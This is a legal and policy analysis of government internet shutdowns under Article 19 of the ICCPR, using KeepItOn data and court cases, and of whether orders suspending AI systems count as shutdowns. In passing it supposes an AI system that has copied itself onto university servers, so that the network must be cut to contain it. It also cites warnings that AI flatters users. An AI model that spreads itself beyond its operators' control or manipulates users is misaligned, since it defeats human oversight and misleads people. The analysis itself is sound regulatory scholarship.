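The evidence that shutdowns fail to achieve their stated aims is weaker. Governments cited public safety for 189 of the shutdowns recorded between 2016 and 2021, and national security for 150. OHCHR observes that spikes in violence followed many of them, and takes this as a sign that shutdowns often do not work. But governments tend to order shutdowns when they expect violence, and some of it would have happened anyway. The figures do not show whether there would have been more or less violence with the network on. They are still a problem for governments,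 which bear the burden of proof and have rarely produced evidence that a shutdown helped.

Some official reasons for shutdowns are probably pretexts. Civil society groups recorded 225 shutdowns during public demonstrations in those six years, and OHCHR concludes that these generally appeared to be aimed at quelling the demonstrations. Some may have served to conceal abuses. Kaye cites Sudan in September 2013, where internet access went down for several hours during a deadly crackdown on protests against higher fuel prices. If the real purpose is to silence critics, the order is unlawful because it has no legitimate aim, and there is no need to consider whether it is proportionate.

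Secrecy makes pretexts hard to detect. In 228 of the shutdowns recorded between 2016 and 2021, across 55 countries, nobody outside government knew the official justification. In 138 cases, observers could not identify the authority that gave the order. When Chad failed to explain a series of shutdowns in 2016, Kaye wrote that this "created the presumption that they were unlawful". The United States has an executive procedure for disrupting mobile service, but the published version is heavily redacted. Kaye considers this secrecy contrary to Article 19, even though the government has not publicly used the procedure.

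A government can avoid secrecy by publishing its shutdown order, and it can reduce the suspicion of a pretext by letting an independent court examine its reasons. But a blanket shutdown would still affect many people and endanger those who need help, because it cuts off a general means of communication. Taking one AI chatbot offline leaves telephones, news sites and messaging apps working, so these two objections are weaker unless hospitals or emergency services depend on the system. A secret order against a chatbot, or one that uses safety as a pretext for silencing criticism, would still deserve as much suspicion as a secret internet shutdown.

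### The governments' reply

Governments have rarely answered the rapporteurs directly. According to APC, a network of internet rights organisations, many states barely discussed the main subjects of Kaye's report when he presented it in 2017, and spoke instead about particular countries and offline violations. The case for shutdowns therefore has to come mostly from governments' defences of particular shutdowns.

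Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, put the argument for shutdowns well in an interview with Politico in September 2019, a month after his government cut off communications in Kashmir. He asked how he could stop terrorists from communicating with their masters while keeping the internet open for other people. States have a duty to protect life, and if terrorists use the same network as everyone else, there may be no milder way to disconnect them.

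This argument about necessity is serious, but it does not establish proportionality. The restrictions in Kashmir lasted many months and deprived students of online classes. India's Supreme Court did not fully accept the government's argument. In January 2020, Voule reports, it held that an indefinite shutdown was unconstitutional and that the authorities could not use shutdowns to suppress dissent. It also required the publication of all shutdown orders and established a review mechanism, although critics told OHCHR that this mechanism was not independent of the executive. Because the court imposed conditions on shutdowns rather than banning them, its position is closer to OHCHR's than to the rapporteurs'.

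Other governments have relied on the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. Article 34 lets states cut off communications that may appear dangerous to their security, and Article 35 lets them suspend international service if they immediately notify other members. Voule wants the agency to declare that neither article authorises internet shutdowns. OHCHR takes the simpler position that states must apply these provisions together with their human rights obligations. That seems right, because a power to suspend a service under one treaty does not release a state from its obligations under another.

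An absolute ban on shutdowns is hardest to defend when the shutdown is small. Suppose the police find a bomb in a railway station that will go off when a phone wired to it receives a message. They have no jammer and cannot move the bomb. A judge authorises them to switch off the mobile network within a few hundred metres for half an hour, while officers clear the building and ambulances wait outside. Thousands of people lose their connections, so this is a shutdown on the broad definitions that Kaye and Voule use, but it is hard to see which condition of Article 19(3) it fails. It would still be suspect on OHCHR's grading because it disrupts a network rather than a single service, but the office would not have to condemn it without looking at the facts.

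The rapporteurs could fairly reply that governments will claim there is a bomb in a railway station whenever people protest. Officials decide quickly, courts often defer to them on security, and a case may take years to reach judgment. For these reasons, a legislature that distrusts its own government could reasonably enact a complete ban and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. But reading a complete ban into the Covenant goes too far. Article 19(3) allows a state to justify a restriction, and the rapporteurs have shown that shutdowns almost always fail that test, but not that every shutdown must fail it.

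## The KeepItOn coalition: what it counts, what it demands and what harm it documents

KeepItOn, the coalition that supplied most of the figures in OHCHR's 2022 report, began in 2016 with about 70 organisations at RightsCon, a digital rights conference held that year in San Francisco. According to Access Now's *Launching STOP*, it had 141 members in 59 countries when its public tracker of shutdowns appeared. *Rising repression meets global resistance*, the coalition's annual report on 2025 by Rosson and Anthonio, puts the membership at more than 366 organisations in 106 countries. Members include rights groups, research centres, media organisations and groups that measure internet traffic. Access Now coordinates the coalition and maintains its data on shutdowns.

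Before elections, the coalition names the countries where it fears a shutdown and appeals to their governments. It appealed to Uganda before the January 2026 vote, but the government still cut internet access and blocked social media. Members also support lawsuits. In 2025 the court of ECOWAS, a bloc of West African states, declared shutdowns in Senegal unlawful. It was the fourth shutdown case the court had heard since 2020. Seven organisations are challenging four shutdowns before Kenya's High Court, and other groups have sued in Tanzania and Kazakhstan.

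The coalition also campaigns at the United Nations. In a 2025 text on the information society, adopted by consensus, the UN General Assembly stressed the importance of "refraining from internet shutdowns and measures that target internet access". Like the Global Digital Compact, the text is a political commitment. Rosson and Anthonio also report that the International Criminal Court has recognised a link between shutdowns and crimes against humanity. That recognition comes from a policy of the court's prosecutor, so it indicates what prosecutors may investigate. No judge has yet ruled on the point.

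The coalition's position is that "not a single shutdown is acceptable". This is stricter than OHCHR's, because KeepItOn counts the blocking of one app as a shutdown, while OHCHR accepts that such a block may be lawful in exceptional circumstances. The annual report welcomes a bill in Bangladesh that would forbid anyone to cut or restrict internet access "under any circumstance". An absolute rule suits a campaign because it leaves governments no room to argue that their case is an exception. But it also means that the people who count shutdowns want to end all of them. Access Now's *Shutdown Tracker Optimization Project (STOP)* (2023) describes the coalition's definition as one developed "for policy advocacy purposes". Access Now publishes the whole dataset, so sceptics can at least check individual entries.

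### How the coalition counts

KeepItOn defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes internet or electronic communications "inaccessible or effectively unusable" for a specific population or within a location. Access Now's *KeepItOn Digital Pamphlet* (2018) adds that the purpose is often to control the flow of information. The definition does not mention governments, so the tracker also records shutdowns by rebels and hackers. Myanmar's military regime imposed 76 of the country's 95 shutdowns in 2025, and eight other perpetrators, including foreign governments and armed groups fighting the regime, imposed the other 19. A hacker group claimed responsibility for taking much of Houthi-held Yemen offline for over an hour. Because the ICCPR binds states, the coalition's total is not a count of treaty violations.

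The coalition interprets "intentional" broadly. It counts Russian missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, which took down the internet in several regions, although the attackers may have mainly wanted to cut the electricity. It also counts a case in Chad, where the authorities suddenly demanded permit fees for Starlink, a satellite internet service, and two refugee camps lost their only connection for three days.

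The coalition finds shutdowns by combining technical measurements with news reports and personal accounts, according to Access Now's *keepiton data methodology*. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone, because nationwide measurements may not register a cut in a few neighbourhoods, and residents there cannot easily tell a government order from a broken cable. The Internet Society (2026) uses the same definition of a shutdown for its own tracker but generally requires more specific technical data before it adds an event. KeepItOn's method should therefore catch more shutdowns in places that are hard to measure, but with less certainty about some of them.

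The coalition counts roughly one shutdown for each deliberate decision to impose one. During school exams in 2025, Iraq cut the internet 36 times nationwide and another 16 times in its Kurdistan region. The coalition counts these 52 disruptions as six shutdowns, one for each exam period. This rule makes sense for studying how often governments choose to disconnect people, but it understates how often people lose access.

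The coalition seems to count a shutdown again if it continues into a new year. Equatorial Guinea has one entry for 2025, although it cut off the island of Annobón in July 2024, and Venezuela's 2025 total includes blocks that began in August 2024. If this is the general practice, the annual figure is the number of shutdowns in force during the year, which is larger than the number that began that year.

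Totals also change after publication as partners report shutdowns that the coalition missed. Access Now first counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries for 2024, and later raised the count to 304 in 55. Comparisons between years are more reliable with the latest version of the whole series, because the most recent year has had the least time for corrections.

### The record since 2016

OHCHR used a figure of 931 shutdowns in 74 countries from 2016 to 2021. The revised annual totals are 289 for 2023 and 304 for 2024. In 2025 the coalition documented 313 shutdowns in 52 countries, its highest annual figure so far. People in 100 countries have now experienced at least one shutdown. Access Now's *#KeepItOn Data Dashboard* draws on 2,102 shutdowns recorded since 2016.

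Myanmar had the most recorded shutdowns in 2025, with 95, ahead of India with 65 and Pakistan with 20. Rosson and Anthonio think the true number in Myanmar is probably higher because the war makes information hard to obtain. India's figure was its lowest since 2017. Indian law requires officials to publish shutdown orders, at least in principle, which makes Indian shutdowns easier to find than most. Elsewhere, governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns connected to protests.

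Armed conflict was the leading trigger for the third year running, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries. Protests and political instability led to 64 shutdowns, 11 were meant to prevent cheating in exams, and 12 accompanied elections, though six of those 12 were also responses to protests. Blocks on communications platforms rose from 58 in 2023 to 77 in 2024 and 94 in 2025. Facebook and WhatsApp were the most frequent targets, and the annual report describes no blocks on AI services. Cuts to satellite internet rose from four to 14 in a year, as more people used it to get around other shutdowns.

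A total of this kind cannot show how severe shutdowns are. Each of the following is its country's only entry for 2025:

| Country | What people lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Angola | Internet services | At least three hours |
| United States | TikTok and its owner's other apps | 14 hours |
| Papua New Guinea | Facebook | Two days |
| Albania | TikTok | One year |
| Equatorial Guinea | All internet access on Annobón | Since July 2024 |

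The coalition also does not try, in its total, to distinguish a shutdown that a court has approved from one that nobody has reviewed. The American entry resulted from a statute that the US Supreme Court had upheld, while Angola cut the internet ahead of planned protests over fuel prices. A legal assessment has to treat these two cases very differently.

The rise from 304 shutdowns in 2024 to 313 in 2025 is also too small to mean much. In Russia, partners have reported hundreds or even thousands of disruptions since May 2025, which officials mostly justified as a defence against Ukrainian drones. The coalition has not yet verified most of them and lists only 17 shutdowns that Russian authorities imposed at home in 2025. The world total could change by more than nine depending on how the coalition groups these events. The longer upward trend is more convincing, though some of it must reflect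 better detection because the coalition has grown fivefold.

### Iran's blackouts of 2026

Iran's government imposed two national blackouts in 2026, and two research teams have reconstructed them in unusual detail. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) combines public data from monitoring groups with traffic figures from one company that carries data to and from Iran. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026), a preprint, uses six months of daily scans that record which internet addresses respond. It compares them with public routing records and, from April, with the researchers' own probes from five cities outside Iran.

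Local cuts began on 29 December 2025 in Tehran and several provincial cities, as protests spread. People on the ground reported these cuts, but most were too small to appear in national data. On 8 January, traffic across the country started to fall at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. Only about 3% of the networks that monitors probed still responded. At first the authorities also cut much of Iran's domestic network and landline telephone service, so people inside the country could not easily reach one another either. The number of visible devices fell 98%, from about 935,000 to roughly 19,000 by 24 January.

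The studies disagree about when this blackout ended. Aceto and colleagues give 18 January, when some traffic returned, but they also report that it fell back almost to zero soon afterwards. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka give 25 January, which better fits what users experienced. Even then, traffic recovered only to about a quarter of its earlier level. The government had moved to an allowlist, letting through approved services and blocking the rest. The list included Google's search engine and ChatGPT but not Instagram, Telegram or YouTube.

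The second blackout began when the United States and Israel started military operations against Iran on 28 February. Connectivity fell to about 4% of its usual level and, a day later, to about 1%. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the start to 1 March, when 99% of the devices in their data had stopped responding, though they saw the first losses a day earlier. The blackout lasted 86 days, until 26 May, and was the longest on record for Iran. In late March and early April, 10,000 to 11,000 devices were visible from abroad, about 1% of the January figure.

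These percentages are shares of addresses that answer a signal from outside Iran. They don't mean that one Iranian in a hundred was still online, since many phones can share an address and much of the equipment that remained visible belonged to network operators. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also couldn't observe Iran's domestic network, which can keep government and other critical services running when the international connection is down.

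Unlike Egypt in 2011, Iran relied on packet filtering. Its state-run international gateway filtered traffic while most Iranian networks kept announcing their routes, so between 80% and 88% of Iran's address blocks still looked reachable in the public routing record throughout the shutdown, as they did before and after. The restoration was just as hard to see there. Probes from all five cities found the same 430 or so blocks coming back within about 18 hours on 26 May, which suggests a single central decision.

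Device counts became misleading at this point. Within about three weeks the scans showed 3.34 million visible devices in Iran, 3.6 times the number before the blackouts. When Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka contacted a sample of these addresses, they received identical empty replies, some from addresses that cannot belong to any device. Equipment at the gateway was evidently generating the replies, and about 89% of the counted devices did not exist. A researcher who relied on the scans alone would have concluded that Iran was better connected after the 86-day blackout than before it.

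The two studies agree on the main facts, but they are not fully independent. Aceto and colleagues depend heavily on a few monitoring projects, most of them American, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka use one of the same projects to date the January cut. Still, the evidence that almost all international traffic stopped is very strong, because traffic measurements, probes and scans would all have to be wrong for that conclusion to be false.

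### What shutdowns do to people

These measurements show that people lost their connections, but the evidence of what happened to them afterwards comes mostly from witnesses and aid workers.

In wartime, people use phones to warn one another of attacks. In January 2025, Myanmar's military cut phone and internet service in Tamu township while its aircraft were bombing nearby towns. A humanitarian worker said residents watched their phone signal and took shelter as soon as it dropped, because they had learned that this meant an airstrike was coming. An activist elsewhere in Myanmar said that when someone falls ill in a village without internet, another villager has to ride a motorbike over rough, dangerous roads to get help.

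Natural disasters make the same problem worse. When the strongest earthquake in Myanmar's history killed more than 2,000 people in March 2025, existing shutdowns severely hampered the rescue, according to Rosson and Anthonio. Aid agencies also depend on the network. The Democratic Republic of the Congo cut internet access in the city of Goma in January 2025, during a rebel offensive, and a UN humanitarian official said relief work would remain "severely hindered" until the connection was fully restored.

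Some medical harm occurs far from any front line. The news site The Insider reported that mobile shutdowns had left thousands of Russian parents unable to remotely monitor the blood sugar of their children with diabetes. Shutdowns also disrupt schooling. A Russian parent whose son takes some of his classes online described children going from one relative's flat to another in search of a connection. In Afghanistan, where the Taliban bar women and girls from secondary school and most work, the 2025 shutdowns took away one of their last sources of outside information.

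Shutdowns can also conceal abuses. The coalition recorded 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided in time and place with killings, torture, rape or apparent war crimes, and at least 241 since 2022. This overlap does not prove that a shutdown caused or enabled an abuse, since governments at war may cut access and commit abuses for separate reasons. Individual cases are more persuasive. During Tanzania's five-day national blackout in October 2025, security forces shot protesters, and much of the video evidence reached the public only in small batches or after service returned. The Iranian authorities killed protesters during the January blackout. By 12 February a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths, including some among the security forces, and was still investigating 11,730 more.

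This evidence shows convincingly how shutdowns hurt people, but not how many. In Goma, fighting had already displaced large numbers of people, and Myanmar's rescuers would have faced damaged roads and a civil war even with a working network. Nobody has produced a reliable estimate of how many additional deaths a shutdown caused. The coalition also collects testimony from people harmed by shutdowns but does not look for people who may have been safer because of one. That omission matters less than it might, because the government bears the burden of proving a benefit.

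### Economic estimates

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a US research institute, produced the best-known estimate of economic cost. He calculated that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries cost at least $2.4 billion in the year to June 2016. Calculations of this type start from a country's daily output and estimate how much of it depends on the internet. If a country produces $100 million a day and 5% of that depends on the internet, a four-day national blackout would cost about $20 million, and one that reached half the economy about $10 million.

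The result depends on the 5% figure, which is usually a guess. The method can overstate the loss, because a customer who cannot order a fridge on Tuesday may order it on Friday. It can also understate the loss if card payments fail and shops that sell nothing online have to close, or if investors go elsewhere. NetBlocks, an internet monitoring group, has an online calculator that builds on the Brookings method, and Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* fairly describes its results as "rough estimates".

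OHCHR cites a World Bank estimate that shutdowns cost Myanmar nearly $2.8 billion between February and December 2021. Myanmar's army seized power that February, and strikes, violence and the pandemic were also damaging the economy. To separate the effect of the shutdowns from that of the coup, we would need to know how the economy would have performed under military rule with the internet on. It is reasonable to conclude that long shutdowns are expensive, but an official weighing a particular order should not rely heavily on a precise figure.

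### Shutdowns with no end date

Most of these estimates assume that a shutdown ends. In their October 2026 analysis, *Deliberately forgotten*, Rosson and Anthonio warn that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year as perpetrators try to keep whole populations permanently offline. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* reports that 75 shutdowns in 33 countries continued from 2025 into 2026, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier.

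Some shutdowns that continue into a new year have a fixed term, such as Albania's one-year ban on TikTok, which ran into 2026. Many of the others are blocks on particular platforms. Russia alone was blocking 11 nationwide in early 2026, including WhatsApp, Signal and YouTube, and Latvia has blocked two Russian social networks since 2022. A permanent block on one platform is a serious restriction, but people can still reach the rest of the internet.

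Annobón fits the warning much better. Equatorial Guinea's government cut off the island's internet after a crackdown on protesters in July 2024, and the annual report found the island still offline in March 2026. Banking, health care and emergency services have suffered, and some residents have to travel to another country to get online.

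## Step one: deciding whether an order against an AI system is a shutdown

An official who wants to take an AI system offline should first decide whether the order would be an internet shutdown, because OHCHR presumes that shutdowns are disproportionate and rules out blanket ones altogether. If the order would not be a shutdown, the government may still have to justify restricting expression, but the poor record of past shutdowns is not evidence against the order.

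### The elements of the definition

In paragraph 4 of its 2022 report, OHCHR defines shutdowns as measures by or for a government that intentionally disrupt people's access to or use of online "information and communications systems". These include limiting many people's ability to use online communication tools, either by restricting connectivity in general or by obstructing services "necessary for interactive communications", such as social media and messaging. The definition has four elements: a government measure, an intention to disrupt, a large number of people affected, and the loss of online communication.

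A company that withdraws its own model after a bad safety test has not imposed a shutdown, because no government took part. But OHCHR notes that governments also use extralegal pressure, and companies have reported threats against their employees and infrastructure. If a company withdraws a model the same day a minister calls, the withdrawal is probably a government measure, whatever reason the company gives.

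A good motive may help to justify a disruption but does not make it unintentional. A government that has a chatbot switched off because it helps people make poison wants to prevent poisonings, and it intends to do so by cutting users off from the chatbot. A loss that the government foresees but does not want is harder to classify. Suppose a regulator closes a data centre to stop an AI system, knowing that a messaging app on the same machines will fail too. It would be safer to treat the loss of the app as intended, because otherwise a government could disconnect people from one service by targeting another on the same machines.

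OHCHR gives no figure for "a large number of people". It mentions shutdowns that target single neighbourhoods, so a few thousand people are probably enough.

The communication element is the hardest to apply to AI. OHCHR's opening words cover "information" systems as well as communications, and a chatbot is an online information system in the ordinary sense. But a newspaper's website is one too, so this reading would make every blocked news page a shutdown. OHCHR's examples are services people use to reach one another, which favours a narrower reading. That reading may not last, because OHCHR expects the definition to change as technology develops.

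### How the trackers draw the line

KeepItOn's definition is wider than OHCHR's in some respects. It doesn't require a government or a large number of people, only "a specific population" or a location. If an armed group cut off a town to stop an AI system, KeepItOn could count that as a shutdown, but OHCHR could not. Access Now also lists the judiciary among the bodies that impose shutdowns, so an order approved by a judge can still appear in the data. But the tracker only records disruptions that last longer than an hour, so it would leave out an emergency stop that engineers reversed after forty minutes.

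KeepItOn counts the blocking of a single platform as a shutdown if people use the platform to exchange messages or information with one another. Access Now classes the blocking of news and broadcast sites as censorship, because communication there runs one way, but still regards it as an interference with freedom of expression.

The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* generally does not count blocks on particular sites as shutdowns, but it does count a national block on one of a country's top ten web services. It also excludes censorship of information or news services. A national block on a popular chatbot could fall under both the top-ten rule and the exclusion for information services, and it is unclear which would prevail.

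Definitions of a shutdown differ on whether it can be permanent. Steven Feldstein, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2022), a US think tank, considers fixed start and end dates inherent in the idea of a shutdown. He describes confusion over whether lasting controls still qualify or are better understood as permanent limits on access. If fixed dates are required, the permanent withdrawal of a model could not be a shutdown. Access Now, by contrast, counts an ongoing platform block once for every year it lasts. A government would gain little by making its order permanent to avoid having it classed as a shutdown, because a restriction with no end is harder to justify under Article 19(3).

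Access Now names no AI services in its description of its public dataset. Facebook, X, WhatsApp, Instagram and Telegram have their own columns, and others, such as Signal, TikTok and Grindr, share one. A blocked chatbot would also go in the shared column, if the coalition counted it, so the data could include such a block even without an AI column. If a search found none, a government might still have blocked a chatbot, since Access Now says that platform blocks have historically been under-reported.

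The closest case in the coalition's annual report is Togo's block on DuckDuckGo, a search engine, during protests in 2025. Rosson and Anthonio list it with blocks on Facebook, Signal, Telegram and YouTube in Togo's only entry for the year, so the case does not show whether the coalition would count a block on a search engine alone as a shutdown.

### Five kinds of order

AI suspension orders range from stopping an experiment inside a company to disconnecting a city. The table applies OHCHR's definition to five of them.

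| Order | Who loses access to what | Elements met | Is it a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a developer's internal training run or agents | The developer's staff lose an experiment or a tool | Government measure | No |
| Switch off one capability of a public model | Users lose one function and keep the rest | Government measure, intention, usually many people | Rarely |
| Withdraw a public model | Its users, possibly worldwide, lose the model | Government measure, intention, many people; communication is disputed | Probably not, for an ordinary chatbot |
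| Make network operators block an AI service | Users in one country lose the service | Government measure, intention, many people; communication is disputed | Probably not, for an ordinary chatbot |
| Cut a network to contain an AI that has spread | Everyone on the network loses all online services | All four | Yes, unless very few people use the network |

An order to stop a company's internal work can still affect the public, so the official has to ask what people outside the company will lose, even if every computer involved is in the company's own building. Suppose inspectors halt a group of AI agents that test software for the company's engineers. The engineers go back to testing by hand, and nobody outside notices. But if the same agents keep a messaging service running, its customers may be unable to reach one another.

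Switching off a capability affects some users far more than others. A government worried about fraud with cloned voices might order a developer to disable a model's speech function. Most users would carry on typing, but a blind user might lose the whole service. The OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression and three regional counterparts adopted in October 2025, notes that such features make information more accessible, particularly to people with disabilities. (The OSCE is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.)

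A government could also order a chatbot to refuse all questions about a minister's finances. This looks even less like a shutdown, since the chatbot would still answer other questions, but it is censorship and much harder to defend than a week's suspension to repair a dangerous fault. An order's resemblance to a shutdown is therefore a poor guide to whether it is lawful.

A withdrawal and a block can both cut a person off from a chatbot, but they differ in what else they affect. A withdrawal happens on the developer's computers, so the developer's home government can remove a model from users everywhere, including people who cannot vote there. A withdrawal can also disable products that other companies have built on the model. A network block leaves the system running and available abroad. Engineers would use the same methods as they would to block WhatsApp, with the same risk of disabling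 unrelated services that share an address.

Some users will get around a national block with virtual private networks. OHCHR says states should not ban or block these tools. A government that did so to enforce its order against a chatbot would interfere with people's communication in general, which is much closer to a shutdown.

Cutting off a network is a shutdown even if the target is software. If an AI system has copied itself onto a university's servers and the government has the campus disconnected, 30,000 students lose their email, messages and news. The government intends that loss, because it is using the disconnection to contain the system. Disconnecting the whole city would be a blanket shutdown, and OHCHR makes no exception for dangerous AI systems. Isolating a few servers while students and staff stay online would not meet the definition.

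### Is a chatbot a means of communication?

Whether a chatbot counts as a communication platform determines how to classify both the withdrawal of a model and a national block. Access Now counts platform blocks as shutdowns because people depend on these services to reach one another during disasters, protests and wars. A chatbot is interactive in the ordinary sense, since it replies to what the user writes, but someone who loses it can still warn a neighbour about a flood. The joint declaration affirms that AI cannot itself claim human rights, so an order against the chatbot does not cut off a second person's speech. A chatbot used for this kind of exchange is closer to a search engine or an encyclopaedia.

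Some AI services do carry communication between people. An immigrant who does not speak the local language may be able to talk to her child's teacher only through an AI interpreter. If many people rely on the service in this way, an order to block it could fully meet OHCHR's definition of a shutdown. An AI agent that sends its owner's email is a weaker case, because the owner can still use the mailbox without it.

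Most chatbots are better described as a "source of information". That could change as people's habits change. OHCHR observes that disrupting a channel affects people more the longer they use it and the more popular it becomes.

### Is access to an AI service protected expression?

Article 19 also protects people who are only seeking information, and the UN Human Rights Committee applies its test to search engines. Someone who asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give is seeking information too, and it would be odd to protect that question only when it is typed into a search engine.

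Recent legal scholarship supports this view. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers whether rules on chatbots could infringe users' rights even if users remain free to ask anything. It draws on the philosopher Marciel, who argues that democracy needs a right to information because demagogues can easily manipulate uninformed citizens. It also cites Volokh and colleagues, who think people's growing use of AI to find and combine information justifies protecting AI as a source. Another scholar, Marco Bassini, points to Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information without interference by public authorities.

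*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues similarly that the First Amendment to the US Constitution covers AI output to the extent that the output helps an audience receive information and test ideas. The article also cites sceptics, including Manheim and Atik, who argue that the amendment has only a limited reach over AI output.

The Covenant expressly protects people who receive information, so the objection that a machine expresses nothing matters less, even if it is true. A government that confiscated every copy of a computer-generated tide table would prevent sailors from receiving information they need, although the table expresses nobody's opinion.

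A more serious objection is that Article 19 protects access to information, not to a particular product. A user who can find the same facts in a library or through a search engine may lose only some convenience. But that convenience can matter a good deal. The OSCE declaration credits generative AI with breaking down barriers of language, technical knowledge and format, and a tenant who cannot follow a housing statute may understand a chatbot's explanation of it. The treaty also lets individuals choose the medium. Removing a chatbot is therefore a restriction, though a lighter one where good alternatives remain.

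People may have few good alternatives to an AI system that is ordered offline. Khan argues in her final report that a small group of governments, platforms and AI companies increasingly shapes the digital information environment, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*. Where one company dominates, a single order could remove much of what people use to look things up.

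The right to information can also count in favour of an order. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that this right might oblige democratic governments to intervene more actively in what information circulates. The joint declaration warns that AI systems can undermine the right to accurate and pluralistic information by flattering users and mirroring their beliefs. Khan shares this concern. GICJ, a Geneva-based advocacy organisation, reports that she told the Human Rights Council that "AI has run amok". At a June 2026 press conference, recorded in OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, she complained that innovation seems to have no human rights guardrails.

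These remarks support regulating AI more than they support a right to use it. But Khan also told reporters that states must never prohibit legitimate expression. Under the joint declaration, when states respond to the risks of AI, any restriction on seeking, receiving or imparting information must meet the four conditions in Article 19(3). A chatbot's dangers may therefore justify a restriction, but Article 19 still applies. Neither the declaration nor the scholarship is binding, but the treaty's own words support the same conclusion.

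Developers who decide how a model answers and what it refuses may have a separate claim, because they make choices about content, as an editor does. The Covenant protects individuals, so the claim would belong to these developers and not to their company. Their case would be strong against an order that stopped them from publishing research, but weak against one that halted an unpublished training run.

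### Orders outside the definition

An order that is not a shutdown is not subject to the presumption against shutdowns, but it must still pass the Article 19(3) test if it interferes with users' or developers' expression.

Strictly, OHCHR's six requirements also apply only to shutdowns. But four of them rest on the Covenant itself, so they still apply when a government suspends a chatbot. The other two, prior authorisation and advance notice, would apply only by analogy, and a government that ignored them would not be going against OHCHR's recommendation.

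Suppose a regulator suspends a chatbot for a week because it is revealing users' medical records. The regulator must identify its legal power, prove the leak and explain why a smaller measure would not stop the leak. If the regulator cut a city's mobile data for the same reason, it would have to do all this and also overcome OHCHR's view that such cuts are likely to be disproportionate.

Some orders do not restrict expression. For example, an order to halt an unreleased model's training usually takes no information from the public and silences nobody. If the order also forbids employees to mention that it exists, that secrecy clause restricts expression and needs its own justification.

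### Work, health and education

Taking away an AI service can affect rights outside the ICCPR, such as the rights to work, health and education in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. OHCHR explains that states may limit these rights only in ways compatible with the nature of the rights and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

OHCHR considers internet access central to all three rights. A single AI service is not necessarily central to them, because people who lose it still have the rest of the internet. The joint declaration says only that fair access to AI's benefits can help people meet their labour, economic, cultural and social needs. An order engages these rights if people depend on the service for something they cannot easily get elsewhere.

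Some evidence suggests that people rely on AI for health information. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found that participants who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health valued the detailed, personal answers, low cost and round-the-clock availability, though some avoided chatbots for serious health problems. If a government took a chatbot offline, a woman who could call a clinic in the morning would lose less than one who had nobody else to ask. The study doesn't estimate how many people would go without care if these services were withdrawn.

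People's dependence on AI at work and school varies just as much. Losing an AI assistant is an inconvenience for a programmer who writes code more slowly without it, but a deaf shop worker who uses live AI captions to follow what customers say may lose their job without them. A pupil with a teacher in the room can manage without an AI tutor more easily than one whose remote school relies on it for most lessons.

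An order against an unreleased model will normally engage none of these rights, because nobody outside the company depends on it. The same is true of an order against a feature that makes novelty portraits, even if millions of people enjoy it, and probably of an order to withdraw a model if its developer moves all users to an adequate older version the same day. The number of users is a poor measure of dependence, since a service with only a few thousand may provide the only captions that a country's deaf students can afford.

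## Step two: checking the legal basis and the aim

If an order against an AI system would restrict anyone's expression, the official must identify the law that permits it and the aim it serves. Legality comes first because it is usually the easiest condition to check. A court can strike down an order with no legal basis without deciding how dangerous the system was.

### What "provided by law" demands

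A government needs a public law that tells people when officials may act and how far their power goes. If a statute lets the interior minister take any measure that public order requires, a company that receives an order under it cannot tell whether the statute covers AI systems. A judge can check the order only against the minister's own opinion.

Shutdown orders often have a weak legal basis. OHCHR finds that when governments do cite a law, it is generally a vague one that leaves officials wide discretion. Between 2016 and 2021, governments justified 132 recorded shutdowns as necessary to control hate speech, disinformation or other content they considered illegal or harmful. OHCHR warns that many laws on these subjects are so ambiguous that officials can use them for political ends.

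### The Togo judgment and the cases that followed

The court of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, applied the legality rule to a shutdown in *Amnesty International Togo v The Togolese Republic* (2020). In August 2017, protesters in Togo began demanding a two-term limit on the presidency. The internet went down the following month, when an opposition party had called three days of demonstrations. Seven organisations and a journalist sued. They said the operators Togocel and Moov had orders to keep diplomatic and government services connected and restrict everyone else. Togo did not deny the shutdown, but said that hate speech and incitement were spreading online and that it feared a civil war.

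The judges called internet access a "derivative right" rather than strictly a fundamental one. The law must protect it because people use the internet to exercise their freedom of expression, so a government may interfere with access only under a law that specifies the grounds. The applicants argued that Togo had no such law in 2017 and could not rely on one passed later. Togo then had to prove otherwise, but it cited no law. The court accepted that Togo's national security argument had merit, but found a violation of Article 9 of the African Charter because Togo had shown no legal basis.

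The court did not need to decide whether the shutdown was necessary or proportionate, so the judgment does not show that a shutdown under a well-drafted statute would have been unlawful. Kaye (2020), in *Amicus Curiae Submission Pursuant to the Inherent Jurisdiction of This Honourable Court*, gave the judges his analysis of internet restrictions. The judges called the outside briefs instructive but said the parties' arguments had guided them sufficiently. The case is therefore weak support for his view that shutdowns always fail the necessity condition.

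The court ordered Togo to pay each applicant 2 million CFA francs (about €3,050), take measures to prevent another such shutdown, and enact laws and safeguards that meet international standards on free expression. But the judges refused, without explaining why, to condemn a draft cybercrime law that the applicants said would let the government cut the internet whenever it wished. A government could respond to such a judgment by passing a law that permits shutdowns. That law would satisfy the legality condition only if it set clear limits, and any shutdown under it would still have to pass the rest of the test.

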